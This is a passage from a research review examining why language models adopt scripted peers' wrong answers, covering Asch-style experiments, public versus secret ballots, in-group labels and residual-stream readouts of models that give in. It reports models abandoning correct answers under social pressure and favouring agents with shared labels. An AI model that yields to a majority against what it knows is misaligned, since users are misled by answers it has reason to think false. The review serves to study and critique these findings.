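The named prompt contains the word "conformity", so it may work much like a request to conform, even on a model that knows nothing about Asch. Bose acknowledges this and proposes a control with the wrong label, but did not run it. For example, the prompt for the line task could announce a study of anchoring, the effect of an arbitrary number on a person's estimate. If gpt-oss-120B still followed its peers, announcing a psychology experiment would be enough to make it yield. If it stopped, the specific name would matter, but the model could be either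 recognising the experiment or responding to the word "conformity". A made-up title, such as "the Keller conformity experiment", could help separate these two explanations, because the model would have no famous study to recall.

The personas have a similar problem, because valuing group harmony is close to a description of conforming, and being comfortable disagreeing is close to a description of resisting. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models, but this may only show that the models follow instructions. Bose therefore attributes the results to particular sentences, not to a personality trait.

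Even with new material, a model could still be following a social script. If it has learned how subjects behave in conformity experiments, it can apply this to glyphs as easily as to lines once the prompt names the experiment. PsyAgentBench's framing test makes this more plausible. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when options are described as gains, and a gamble when the same options are described as losses. When the prompt named the study, this change in wording shifted gpt-oss-120B's preference for the sure option by about 62 percentage points in the textbook scenario and 79 in invented ones. If the model were recalling the textbook result, the effect should have been larger in the textbook scenario.

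### Removing the speaker

Ni and Zou (2026) remark in *Silent Dissent*, a study of models' internal states, that part of language models' apparent conformity arises without any speaker. They cite Hu and Qu's *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, which deleted the peers from the prompt but kept their answer.

Hu and Qu gave questions from seven test sets to six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read an inserted block of text, and answered again with its first answer still in view. In the main conditions, the block consisted of six lines that all asserted the wrong option the model had rated most likely. Only the supposed source of the lines changed. The table gives the share of initially right answers that became wrong:

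| Inserted text | Right answers lost (percent) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7 |
| Six assertions of an option that does not exist | 15.2 |
| Six assertions of a wrong option, no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4 |
| Six named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8 |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

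On average, models were less likely to adopt a wrong answer when it was attributed to numbered people than when it had no attribution, but the effect varied by model. The "Person" labels raised the adoption rate from 68.6 to 77.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and also raised it for Gemma 2 9B. They lowered it for the other four models, including Qwen2.5 7B, where it fell from 91.8 to 60.9 percent. Most of the expert panel's additional effect came from the sentence introducing the panel, and replacing "The answer is B" with "Expert 1: The answer is B" had little effect.

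If these models had a strong motive to be accepted by their peers, adding peers should have increased the effect consistently, so the result is evidence against such a motive, at least towards anonymous people in a single exchange. It does not show that the text alone causes most of the yielding when peers are present. A bare assertion might persuade a model because it resembles an answer key, while six people might persuade it because they agree. Subtracting the rate of yielding to a bare assertion from the rate with peers therefore isolates the social effect only if whatever persuades the model without a speaker is equally persuasive with one.

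Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the assertions as evidence. They tested this by giving two of the models six identical assertions and changing only a short description of the source. Right answers became wrong in 98.7 percent of cases when the source was described as an expert, 98.9 percent when it was described as a retrieved reference and 52.0 percent when it was described as an unrelated random string. If the models were simply copying, these rates should not differ, because the answer appears equally often each time. But 52 percent is far above the 7.5 percent of right answers that the same models lost on the same question sets when asked to double-check. This large effect from text labelled irrelevant is easier to explain as copying than as a judgment about evidence.

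One bare assertion overturned 91.6 percent of these two models' right answers, while six identical ones overturned only 74.7 percent. More repetitions should have overturned more answers if the models copied whatever occurs most often, or if they mistook each repetition for fresh evidence. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines begin to look like interference. When the assertions came from distinct speakers, the share of answers overturned rose from 51.3 percent with one speaker to 68.6 percent with three, then fell to 62.7 percent with six.

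The assertions of a nonexistent option had little effect, but this does not rule out copying, because Hu and Qu read only the probabilities of the valid letters. If a question had options A to D and the model was about to copy an E, they recorded whichever valid letter was most likely.

Rewording each assertion left the average almost unchanged, at 65.9 percent, so the models did not need exact repetition. When Hu and Qu hid the options and asked two models to answer in their own words, the assertions overturned 75.4 percent of correct answers. Copying a letter therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though the models may have copied words. In this setting, a simple request to double-check also overturned about 49 percent.

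Deleting the peers also leaves the user in place, so a model that learned in post-training to defer to users might take the bare assertion as the user's correction. But a user is unlikely to correct a model through a corrupted log, and the models still lost 67.7 percent of their right answers when Hu and Qu presented the asserted answer as part of one.

### Why some studies find almost no yielding

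Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may be a response to the experiment's name. That cannot explain the results of Hu and Qu, Soffer and colleagues or Ni and Zou, whose prompts do not mention Asch or conformity. Differences between models cannot be the main reason either, because Llama 3.1 8B took part in all four studies:

| Study | Task | Wrong peers | Yielding (percent) |
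|---|---|---|---|
| Bose, blind prompt | Matching lines | 5 | 0.0 |
| Soffer and colleagues | Matching lines drawn in text | 7 | Above 32 |
| Hu and Qu, numbered people | Multiple-choice questions | 6 | 77.8 |
| Ni and Zou | Completing factual sentences | 3 | 90 |

The measures differ slightly, since Hu and Qu count any change from right to wrong and the others count only answers that match the peers' answer. That difference could hardly explain a range from 0 to 90 percent.

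The two line tasks probably differ in difficulty. The response that mentions 15 units suggests that Bose's prompts gave the lengths as numbers, which are easy to compare. Soffer and colleagues drew each line as a row of equals signs, four per unit of length. Models with up to four billion parameters solved 48 percent of these items when alone, compared with 96 percent for models with at least 27 billion. All five models with eight billion parameters or fewer yielded on more than 32 percent of the line trials, and no larger model did.

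Keeping only the items that a model solves alone does not remove this problem. Suppose a model knows the answer to 22 percent of the items and guesses among three options on the rest. It will get 48 percent right, but more than half of those will be lucky guesses. If adding the peers' answers to the prompt makes it guess again on the items it guessed before, a third of the new guesses will match the peers' option. The model will then appear to conform on about 18 percent of the kept items even if the peers have no influence at all.

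In PsyAgentBench's anchoring test, gpt-oss-120B ignored a suggested number when it could recall the true quantity, but adopted the number almost completely when the quantity was invented. The model may therefore have resisted its peers on the blind line task because its confidence in the answer was high, and it might well follow them on questions where its confidence is lower.

Difficulty does not explain the highest rates, however. Ni and Zou used only facts that a model could complete correctly on its own, along with the simpler facts they depend on. Hu and Qu found that a bare assertion overturned 52 to 70 percent of correct answers, even when a model had initially given them a probability above 99 percent.

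The plausibility of the group's answer explains part of the difference in newer models. In one experiment on frontier models, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models yielded often or almost never, depending on how well the group's word fitted the sentence. When a model had used neither of two words by itself, ten participants could still make it choose one of them 43 percentage points more often on average, if both were fairly close in meaning to its usual word. When one of the two was very different in meaning, the average rise was below one point. A line of the wrong length is more like the very different word. Plausibility mattered much less in the smaller models that Hu and Qu tested, where a randomly chosen wrong option overturned 60.7 percent of right answers and the most tempting one overturned 66.5 percent.

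Models also yield more often when they answer without reasoning. Across nine tasks, the 12 models tested by Soffer and colleagues yielded on 13.3 percent of trials when they could give only a letter and on 6.7 percent when they explained their reasoning first. The rate nearly doubles without reasoning, but the difference of 6.6 percentage points is far too small to account for the range in the table.

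The remaining differences in wording and layout can have very large effects. In Ni and Zou's experiment, the peers all repeat one complete sentence and the prompt ends with the opening words of that sentence, which makes copying especially easy because the model has only to finish it. Replacing a model's own earlier answer with "(answer submitted)" in the same experiment raised the rate for Qwen3.5 4B from 8 to 89 percent, though the questions and the peers' statements were unchanged. The same replacement lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 90 to 71 percent.

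## Experiments that vary publicity, evaluation and group membership

Some experimenters keep the peers' answers the same and change only what the model would gain socially by agreeing. Deutsch and Gerard did this with students by moving them from an open room into booths. A model that treats its peers' answers purely as evidence, or merely copies them, should conform as often in a secret vote as in a public one.

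### A vote with no right answer

Bito and colleagues at the University of Tokyo tested six models on the vote over whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. In the prompt, the researchers assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that its peers, which were scripted, preferred the other. They repeated each prompt 120 times and also swapped the fruits to separate conformity from a general preference for bananas.

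They varied four features of the situation, each with a pair of short statements:

| Feature | One version | Other version | Models that yielded more in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Named ballot, visible to the group | Secret ballot | 4 of 6 |
| Evaluation | The vote counts in a performance review | It does not count | 5 of 6 |
| Future contact | The peers are regular teammates | The peers are strangers the model will not work with again | 4 of 6 |
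| Information | The peers have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting | They have not seen it | 5 of 6 |

The researchers always used a named ballot when they varied evaluation or future contact. They included the last comparison to measure informational influence, because it changes how much the peers know.

GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but yielded much more often when the vote counted in its performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its peers every time in the named ballot, so the prospect of future contact could not make it conform more often. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the four changes, not even to better-informed peers, although it had yielded readily in Hu and Qu's experiment. This may be because the fruit prompt states the model's preference and a small model repeats it.

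The effect of publicity is hard to explain as a use of evidence, because four people wanting a banana is the same evidence about the group's taste whether the ballot is secret or public. Simple copying does not explain it either, since the peers' lines are identical in both versions and the sentence about the ballot never mentions a fruit.

### Assigned preferences and stated stakes

These results show that the models respond to descriptions of a social situation, but they are weaker evidence that the models want to be accepted. Asch's students could see which line was right, so yielding meant saying something they had reason to think false. The models in the fruit vote have only a preference assigned by a sentence, which they can drop without saying anything they have reason to think false. The design therefore cannot separate public compliance from private acceptance.

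The stakes are also explicit in the prompt. In ordinary writing, people use secret ballots to vote as they really wish, and employees facing a review try to please those around them. A model that continues such a scene will conform more under a named ballot or before a review, whether or not it has any stake in the outcome. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the reviewers value agreement, so the model has to infer this, and stories of office life are an obvious source for the inference. A prompt in which the reviewers reward independent judgment would have been informative, because a model that seeks approval should then keep its own choice of fruit, while one that follows a simple script about reviews might still give in.

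It is also unclear which of the two ballot sentences causes the difference. Bito and colleagues compare a named ballot with a secret one, but include no condition in which the prompt leaves the ballot's secrecy unspecified. The named ballot may make models yield more, or the secret ballot may lead them to vote for what the prompt calls their private preference.

The size of the effects is hard to judge because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose the most probable next word. Each model's 120 repetitions are therefore almost identical, and the effective sample is closer to two prompts, one for each assignment of the fruits. A tiny change in the model's word probabilities can move the measured rate from 0 to 100 percent.

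The two Llama models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which is nearly as extreme. With two options, this setting raises the odds between them to the tenth power. Suppose a model gives the peers' fruit a probability of 45 percent under a secret ballot and 55 percent under a named one. Its measured conformity rate would rise from about 12 to 88 percent. The experiment can therefore show which way a sentence pushes these models, but a large change in the rate doesn't necessarily mean the sentence had a strong effect. The researchers could not set a temperature for GPT-5.1.

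### Endorsement and shirt colour

In a second set of tests, Bito and colleagues asked whether a speaker gains influence when others have endorsed it. The prompt opens with a record of two earlier discussions, about a meeting time and a wall colour. In both, agent_57 speaks first, several others agree, and its proposal wins by a wide margin. In the current vote, either agent_57 or a newcomer absent from the record states a preference for the fruit that the model does not favour. Four of the six models followed agent_57 more often than the newcomer, but Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini did not.

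This looks like deference to status, but Agent_57's record also makes his opinion a good guide to what the group will choose. He has been on the winning side twice, so a model trying to predict the outcome, or to find a fruit that most people will like, has reason to give his view more weight.

The researchers then tested whether influence can spread through an irrelevant attribute. They drew on status construction theory, which the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway developed to explain how a trait such as race or gender comes to signal status. According to the theory, people who see others with a trait behave dominantly may come to treat the trait as a sign of status. In the prompt, agent_57 wears a green shirt, and a new speaker, agent_38, wears either green or yellow.

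Three models followed agent_38 more often when he wore green, one followed him more often when he wore yellow, and two never followed him. If shirt colour had no effect and each of the four models that ever followed him was equally likely to favour either colour, at least three would favour green about 31 percent of the time. The colours also differ in ways other than their link to agent_57. In the prompt, agent_74 also wears green and supports the winning proposal on the meeting time, while the only yellow shirt belongs to agent_33, who does not speak in the printed record. An association between the word "green" and being on the winning side would be enough to produce the result.

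### Comparing the model's internal states

Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference between normative and informational conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer of a language model adds to a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that later layers take as input. The researchers recorded this list at every layer just before the model began its answer. They subtracted the numbers for the secret ballot from those for the named ballot to get a difference vector for publicity. They got a second vector, for information, from the prompts with informed and uninformed peers.

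The researchers compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers. They attribute the rise to processing of the output that both conditions share. They suggest that the model may represent the two kinds of conformity differently in its earlier layers, but describe the analysis as unfinished.

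The comparison lacks a control needed to support this reading. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots, and the other in a sentence about a room's walls and lighting. Two unrelated changes would probably produce different vectors in the early layers even if neither affected the vote. Researchers could test this by comparing the vectors from sentence changes that don't affect the conformity rate. The vectors also measure the effect of changing a sentence, not the difference between votes that follow the peers and votes that don't.

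### Majorities from the model's own group and from another

Experimenters can also change what agreement means socially by changing who the peers are. In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are "minimal", meaning divided by something trivial such as a preference for one abstract painter over another.

Soffer and colleagues combined minimal groups with Asch's procedure. They tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks covering line judgments, science questions and logical deduction. Seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, stated only as a letter. One sentence assigned the model to Group Blue, and each peer's line carried the label Group Blue or Group Green. Other prompts used the model's real group, dividing the participants into AI systems and humans, or into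 the model's own family and GPT models.

The conformity rates below are percentages. The last row gives the results of the experiment with people by Abrams and colleagues.

| Division | No labels | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 13.3 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI or human | 13.3 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own family or GPT | 13.3 | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average of the three | 13.3 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
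| People | 32 | 58 | 8 |

An in-group majority nearly doubled conformity among people but raised it by only a quarter among the models. An out-group affected the two more similarly, cutting conformity to a quarter of its usual level among people and to about a third among models with colour labels.

The clearest comparison is between the two labelled conditions, 16.4 and 4.2 percent for the colours, because their prompts differ only in the word after "Group" on the peers' lines. The unlabelled prompt also lacks the sentence about membership, which may itself have an effect. Swapping the colours hardly changed the results, so a preference for blue does not explain them.

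The rise in conformity with an in-group majority was not statistically significant when groups were defined by model family. This was because of one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed on 40.8 percent of trials without labels, far more than any other model, and on fewer trials with every kind of label. Without this model, the rise was significant for all three ways of defining groups.

Judgments about reliability do not easily explain why the models trusted GPT less. The tested models were all small or medium-sized and open-weight, and they might reasonably have expected a GPT model to be at least as accurate as themselves. The colour labels had the largest effect, even though they contain no information about accuracy. Still, the models could have learned to treat an opposing team's claims as less reliable, because opponents in games and competitions sometimes mislead.

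The exception was human majorities, which the models followed about as often as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the models to give weight to human input, or that the models may treat unlabelled participants as human by default. The second explanation would also affect how to interpret the 17.4 percent for AI majorities, because the models would already be treating the "no labels" condition as a human majority.

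Group membership can also be a matter of degree. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced arbitrary labels with similarity between the agents' personas, and showed each agent answers from a similar and a dissimilar peer side by side. According to Soffer and colleagues, agents in that study adopted wrong answers more often from peers who resembled them. Persona similarity isolates the effect of group membership less well than colours do, because a peer with a similar background may be a better source on some questions.

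### When an ally makes matters worse

A single correct ally almost eliminated conformity among Asch's students. Soffer and colleagues repeated this test by having one of the seven peers give the correct answer. Without group labels, the average conformity rate rose only slightly, from 13.3 to 14.1 percent. Five of the 12 models conformed more, while the four largest conformed slightly less. Most of the smaller models gave up the wrong answer only when the right answer had nearly as many supporters among the peers as the wrong one, or more.

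With labels, the ally's effect depended on group membership. The table gives conformity rates in percent, averaged over the three divisions:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct in-group ally | Correct out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Out-group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. But when an out-group ally contradicted an in-group majority, the models followed the majority more often than when nobody contradicted it. If a model weighs evidence, a correct answer from an unreliable peer should help a little or not at all. It could increase errors only if the model treated an out-group member's answer as evidence against that answer.

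Loyalty to the group might produce this pattern, but so might copying the answer that appears beside the model's own group label. Suppose six lines read "Group Blue" followed by C, and one reads "Group Green" followed by B. A model in Group Blue that copies the answer beside its label will answer C. When the majority is Green and the ally is Blue, the same copying leads the model to the ally's correct answer. When all seven peers are Green, there is no Blue line to copy, so the group has little influence.

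Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that a group label may create only a shallow association with an expected answer. Experimenters could test this by replacing the groups with a feature that has no social meaning, such as the ink colour of each answer, and telling the model that its own answer will appear in blue. If the reversal persisted, it would not need a social explanation.

### Credentials and reasoning

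In further trials, Soffer and colleagues described some peers as safety-aligned or safety-audited and others as lacking that credential. When the prompt did not say whether the model itself had the credential, the models conformed to credentialed majorities on 19.6 percent of trials and to uncredentialed ones on 6.2 percent. Copying by label cannot explain this difference.

When the prompt also gave the model the credential, the model followed a credentialed majority on 23.5 percent of trials. Adding a correct ally without the credential raised this to 35.8 percent. The ally also made models without the credential more likely to follow the majority. These models shared the ally's label, so they should have followed the ally if they were completing a pattern or siding with their own group. Instead, they seem to have treated the credential as a sign of reliability, although a safety certificate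 is weak evidence of skill at science questions. Shared membership still had some influence. Models without the credential followed an uncredentialed majority more often than credentialed models did, but not more often than they followed unlabelled peers.

Most group effects shrank when the models explained their reasoning before answering. The conformity rate was then 8.1 percent with an in-group majority, 5.6 percent with an out-group majority and 6.7 percent without labels. Neither difference from the unlabelled rate was significant on average, although the colour labels still had small, significant effects. The effects shrank partly because the models conformed less overall, which left less conformity for the labels to change. As a share of the unlabelled rate, the in-group increase fell from 26 to 20 percent and the out-group reduction fell from 42 to 17 percent. Reasoning therefore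 mainly weakened the models' tendency to conform less to an out-group.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that because the bias shrinks when models reason, it may be a statistical habit, which would be easier to override than a drive. But reasoning also makes a model more confident in the right answer, and even a model with a real social motive would have less reason to yield once it was confident.

### When the prompt states how reliable the peers are

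Most of these prompts don't specify how accurate the model's peers are, but those in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) do. The study adapted the information cascade, an experiment from behavioural economics in which each participant sees a private clue and other people's decisions. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between two diagnoses, two verdicts or two kinds of investment. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, whom the prompt described as human or AI. Within each task, all clues and advisers were equally accurate, at 66.7 percent for the diagnoses, 55 percent for the verdicts and 70 percent for the investments.

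This makes it possible to compute the right answer. Suppose a symptom points to appendicitis, but a clinician diagnoses diverticulitis, the only other possible disease. If the symptom and the clinician are equally accurate, the two diseases are equally likely. If a second clinician agrees with the first, diverticulitis becomes twice as likely as appendicitis. The researchers used the models' stated confidence to estimate how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 is correct, and a higher weight means that the model trusts the source too much.

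| Task | Accuracy of each source (percent) | Private clue | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Diagnoses | 66.7 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investments | 70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The models' confidence rose with the strength of the evidence in all three tasks, as expected under informational influence. When the advisers' answers cancelled out the private clue, the models followed their own clue in 54 percent of diagnoses and 61 percent of investments, but only 40 percent of verdicts. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models mostly use others' answers as evidence, and that high uncertainty adds an effect resembling normative influence.

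The second conclusion does not follow from the design. The verdict task does not reward agreement or expose dissent, and the researchers did not compare public with private answers. A model may give the advisers' opinions too much weight because it treats legal experts as knowing more than the prompt states. Uncertainty and subject matter also changed together, so the result may be due to the legal subject matter rather than weak evidence.

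The overweighting is also less dramatic than it looks from the numbers, because each source provides so little evidence in the verdict task. If two advisers disagree with the private clue, their verdict should have a probability of 55 percent, while the estimated weights imply about 61 percent.

Human and AI advisers had practically the same influence. Soffer and colleagues instead found a preference for AI majorities, but their models answered with only a letter. Zhong and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and said that all the advisers were equally experienced, so the label gave the models no reason to prefer either kind. Expertise may matter more than the label. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), whose subtitle reports that human experts matter more than other language models, says that a model that treats earlier answers as evidence should be influenced by the credibility of whoever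 gave them and the strength of the consensus.

### Favouritism without an answer to follow

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested how agents treat members of two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. The agents have no correct answer to find, so reliability matters less. Each simulation runs 20 agents on the same model for 500 turns. On every turn, the software pairs one agent with another at random. The agent can compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticise.

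Every agent has a trust score for each of the others, which starts at 0.5 and changes by fixed rules. A compliment raises both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raises it by 0.20, and a neutral response leaves it unchanged. The agents see their own scores. Lee ran six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times in each condition.

When the prompts showed group labels, all six models treated members of their own group better. After 500 turns, agents trusted their own group more than the other group, by 0.014 (OLMo 2) to 0.100 (Qwen3). In two consecutive turns, a Qwen3 agent from the Kappa group met two agents it trusted equally. It greeted the one from the Tilon group neutrally and complimented the one from its own group. The models withheld friendly acts from the other group, but they did not criticise or gossip more when they could see the labels, so a count of hostile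 acts would not reveal the bias.

When Lee hid the group labels, the difference in trust was close to zero. The agents could not tell which group their partners belonged to, so they could not have favoured their own. The result confirms that the simulation works as intended, but it is weak evidence for Lee's claim that group identity has to be salient, or noticeable, to cause bias, as it does in people.

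In a more informative test, Lee removed the group labels that the main condition's prompt showed beside every name in the list of trust scores. The prompt then gave only the groups of the agent and its current partner. The bias remained in all six models, at 34 to 80 percent of its earlier size.

Lee also describes small preferences that compound into inequality over hundreds of turns, but the figures can be explained with little compounding. With 500 turns and 190 possible pairs, each pair meets 2.6 times on average. Llama 3.1 8B complimented its own group 12 percentage points more often, and each compliment added 0.15 to trust, so a trust gap of about 0.047 should appear even if trust scores have no effect on later behaviour. The actual gap was 0.033, perhaps because trust cannot rise above 1. The gap kept growing until the end of the simulation, but steady favouritism would also produce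 that.

Lee also tested the effect of scarcity, since conflict between human groups tends to grow when they compete for resources. When Lee limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns, the average trust gap instead shrank in all six models, perhaps partly because the limit blocked some of the acts through which an agent could favour its group.

Lee cites the agents' one-sentence explanations as further support for a social process. When labels were visible, 6.9 to 30.5 percent of the explanations mentioned a group, which Lee interprets as deliberate reasoning about social categories. But most explanations did not mention a group, and the required format puts the explanation after the action, so the model has already chosen when it writes its reason.

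The prompt itself may suggest that the groups matter. It lists the agent's group and its partner's on adjacent lines, along with a personality, a summary of memories and the trust scores. When two partners have the same score, their group is almost the only difference between them, so a model that treats every detail in its instructions as relevant may use the labels. Soffer and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 in which arbitrary labels affected how agents shared resources or trust: Lee's *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* and Wang and colleagues' *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*.

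### Which explanation predicts which result

The table compares a social motive, a social script and a source-reliability heuristic, which is a habit of trusting answers based on who gives them.

| Result | Social motive | Social script | Source reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More yielding in a named ballot | Yes | Yes | No |
| More yielding to informed peers | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Less yielding to an arbitrary out-group than to unlabelled peers | Only if it includes loyalty to a group | Yes | Only if outsiders seem likely to mislead |
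| More errors when an out-group ally is right | Only if it includes loyalty to a group | Possibly | Only if outsiders seem likely to mislead |
| Credentials matter more than shared membership | No | Possibly | Yes |
| More compliments for strangers with the same label | Yes | Yes | No |

Source reliability cannot explain the effects of a named ballot, or why agents compliment strangers from their own group. It works best as an explanation when the prompt gives the model some reason to think one source is more knowledgeable or trustworthy than another.

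If a social motive explains these results, it must take more than one form. A wish for approval could explain the named-ballot result, but as Soffer and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why models agreed less with an out-group than with unlabelled peers. If post-training had taught models to please people, they should also follow human majorities most closely, yet the largest in-group increase came with AI majorities. GPT-5.1's votes are also hard to reconcile with a general wish for acceptance, which should have had some effect when the whole group could see the vote, although the effect may have been too small to change the model's choice.

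The script explanation fits nearly every row, partly because it is so flexible. People in stories give in to their colleagues and also publicly defend their beliefs, so a script could have explained the models' behavior even if they had become more independent under a named ballot. The explanation needs separate evidence of which patterns a model has learned.

Some such evidence exists for group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" and found that the models favoured in-groups and disparaged out-groups, much as people do. According to Soffer and colleagues, the bias was already present in base models. In a commentary on these findings, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) considers biased training data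 the likely source. A base model completing a sentence has no peers, so its bias cannot come from a wish for their approval. This makes a social script a plausible source of the group effects, though it does not show that the same patterns cause a post-trained model to change its answers.

Neither Bito and colleagues nor Soffer and colleagues varied publicity and group membership together. Soffer and colleagues also did not tell the model whether its peers would see its answer. In an experiment that varied both, a model that seeks its group's approval should follow an in-group majority more often when the group can see its vote. If the model instead treats in-group members as better sources, or completes a pattern of labels and letters, hiding its vote should make no difference.

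## What models represent internally when they yield

A model that repeats its peers' wrong answer may have accepted it or may only be stating it. Asking again without the peers cannot settle which, so several researchers have examined what models compute as they give in.

### Reading the layers between prompt and answer

For each word of its prompt, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer adds to. After the last layer, the model rescales this list and multiplies it by a fixed table to get a score for each word in its vocabulary, and these scores set the probabilities of the next word. In earlier layers, the list holds intermediate results that people cannot read directly.

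The logit lens converts one of these earlier lists into word scores, as though the model ended at that layer. If *h* is the list after some layer and *W* is the fixed table, the scores are *W* · norm(*h*), where norm is the rescaling. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, described the method. It works because each layer adds to the list and usually keeps the same coordinates, so a pattern that favours "Spain" at the end often does so earlier too. But the scores from the first layers are often nonsense, and nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows only some of what the lists contain.

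The Jacobian lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by computing how a small change to the list at one layer would alter the final lists for that word and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. The scores are then *W* · norm(*Jh*), and the logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged. Because of the averaging, a high score for a word means that a list like this one tends to make the model output the word at some point, though not necessarily next.

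In one test, the researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5. The lens can therefore find intermediate steps that a model uses to reach its answer.

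### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou used both lenses on models that had yielded to scripted peers. They first tried to read the model's own answer, a multiple-choice letter, at the point where it stated the group's. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The method ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Because it missed a discrepancy they had created, it could not rule out one in the models that yielded to peers, so they tried to read a premise behind the answer instead.

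The example prompt is "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The model first completes the sentence alone, with "Madrid". Three peers then complete it with "Rome", a moderator asks the model to complete it again, and the researchers read the residual stream just before the new answer begins. They look for "Spain", the middle step, which they call the bridge. Neither "Spain" nor "Italy" appears anywhere in the transcript, so the model cannot have copied either word from the text.

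For each question, they checked whether the bridge ranked among the 100 highest-scoring vocabulary items in layers they had chosen beforehand. They then subtracted the result for an unrelated bridge, taken from another question of the same kind. If "Spain" made the top 100 in 90 percent of readings and "Peru" in 5 percent, the readout would be 0.85. They tested each model only on facts it could complete correctly both in one step and in two, which made up 3 to 9 percent of the collection.

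| Model | Gave in (percent) | Jacobian lens, peers agreed with model | Jacobian lens, model gave in | Logit lens, model gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The high figure for Qwen3.5 4B comes from only 54 cases and partly reflects which questions the model gave in on. Comparing the same questions, Ni and Zou found that giving in lowered the readout in every model. It fell to 89 percent of its level with agreeing peers in Qwen3.5 4B and to 6 percent in Llama.

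The size of the readout also depends on the cutoff. With the top 10 instead of the top 100, it falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5 4B and to zero for the other three. With the top 500, it is 0.56 for Gemma and 0.21 for Llama. Without a cutoff, the logit lens also tends to rank the bridge above the unrelated one, in Gemma slightly more strongly than the Jacobian lens does. All four models retain some trace of the bridge, but the contrast between the lenses is less general than it appears in the table.

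The Sagrada Familia question is also a clearer example than most of the data. Three of the models never yielded to a wrong answer about a capital city from anyone, and Qwen3.6 27B did so only 14 times. Nearly all the yielding occurred on other questions, such as which country a person's birth city is in, where the bridge is a city.

Models that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with a readout of 0.40 in the smaller Qwen model, 0.16 in the larger one and 0.21 in Gemma. If the peers answered "Rome" to a question about the Sagrada Familia, a model could infer that they placed it in Italy. But if they say that someone was born in Italy, the birthplace could be any Italian city, so a reading of "Turin" probably reflects an association between the two words. Ni and Zou do not claim that the models work out their peers' premise.

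### Hiding the model's first answer

In the main experiment, the model could still see its first answer, "Madrid", and might have recovered "Spain" from it. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with that answer replaced by "(answer submitted)", and again with models that had not answered before hearing their peers.

| Model | Gave in: answer visible / hidden / never given (percent) | Readout, answer hidden | Readout, never answered |
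|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8 / 89 / 62 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39 / 73 / 77 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 / 36 / 43 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 / 71 / 60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

All four models represented the bridge in both conditions, so they can compute it from the question alone. A model that has not yet answered has no earlier position to hold on to, yet it still represents the bridge while stating the group's answer. The representation therefore looks less like something left over from an opinion the model suppressed.

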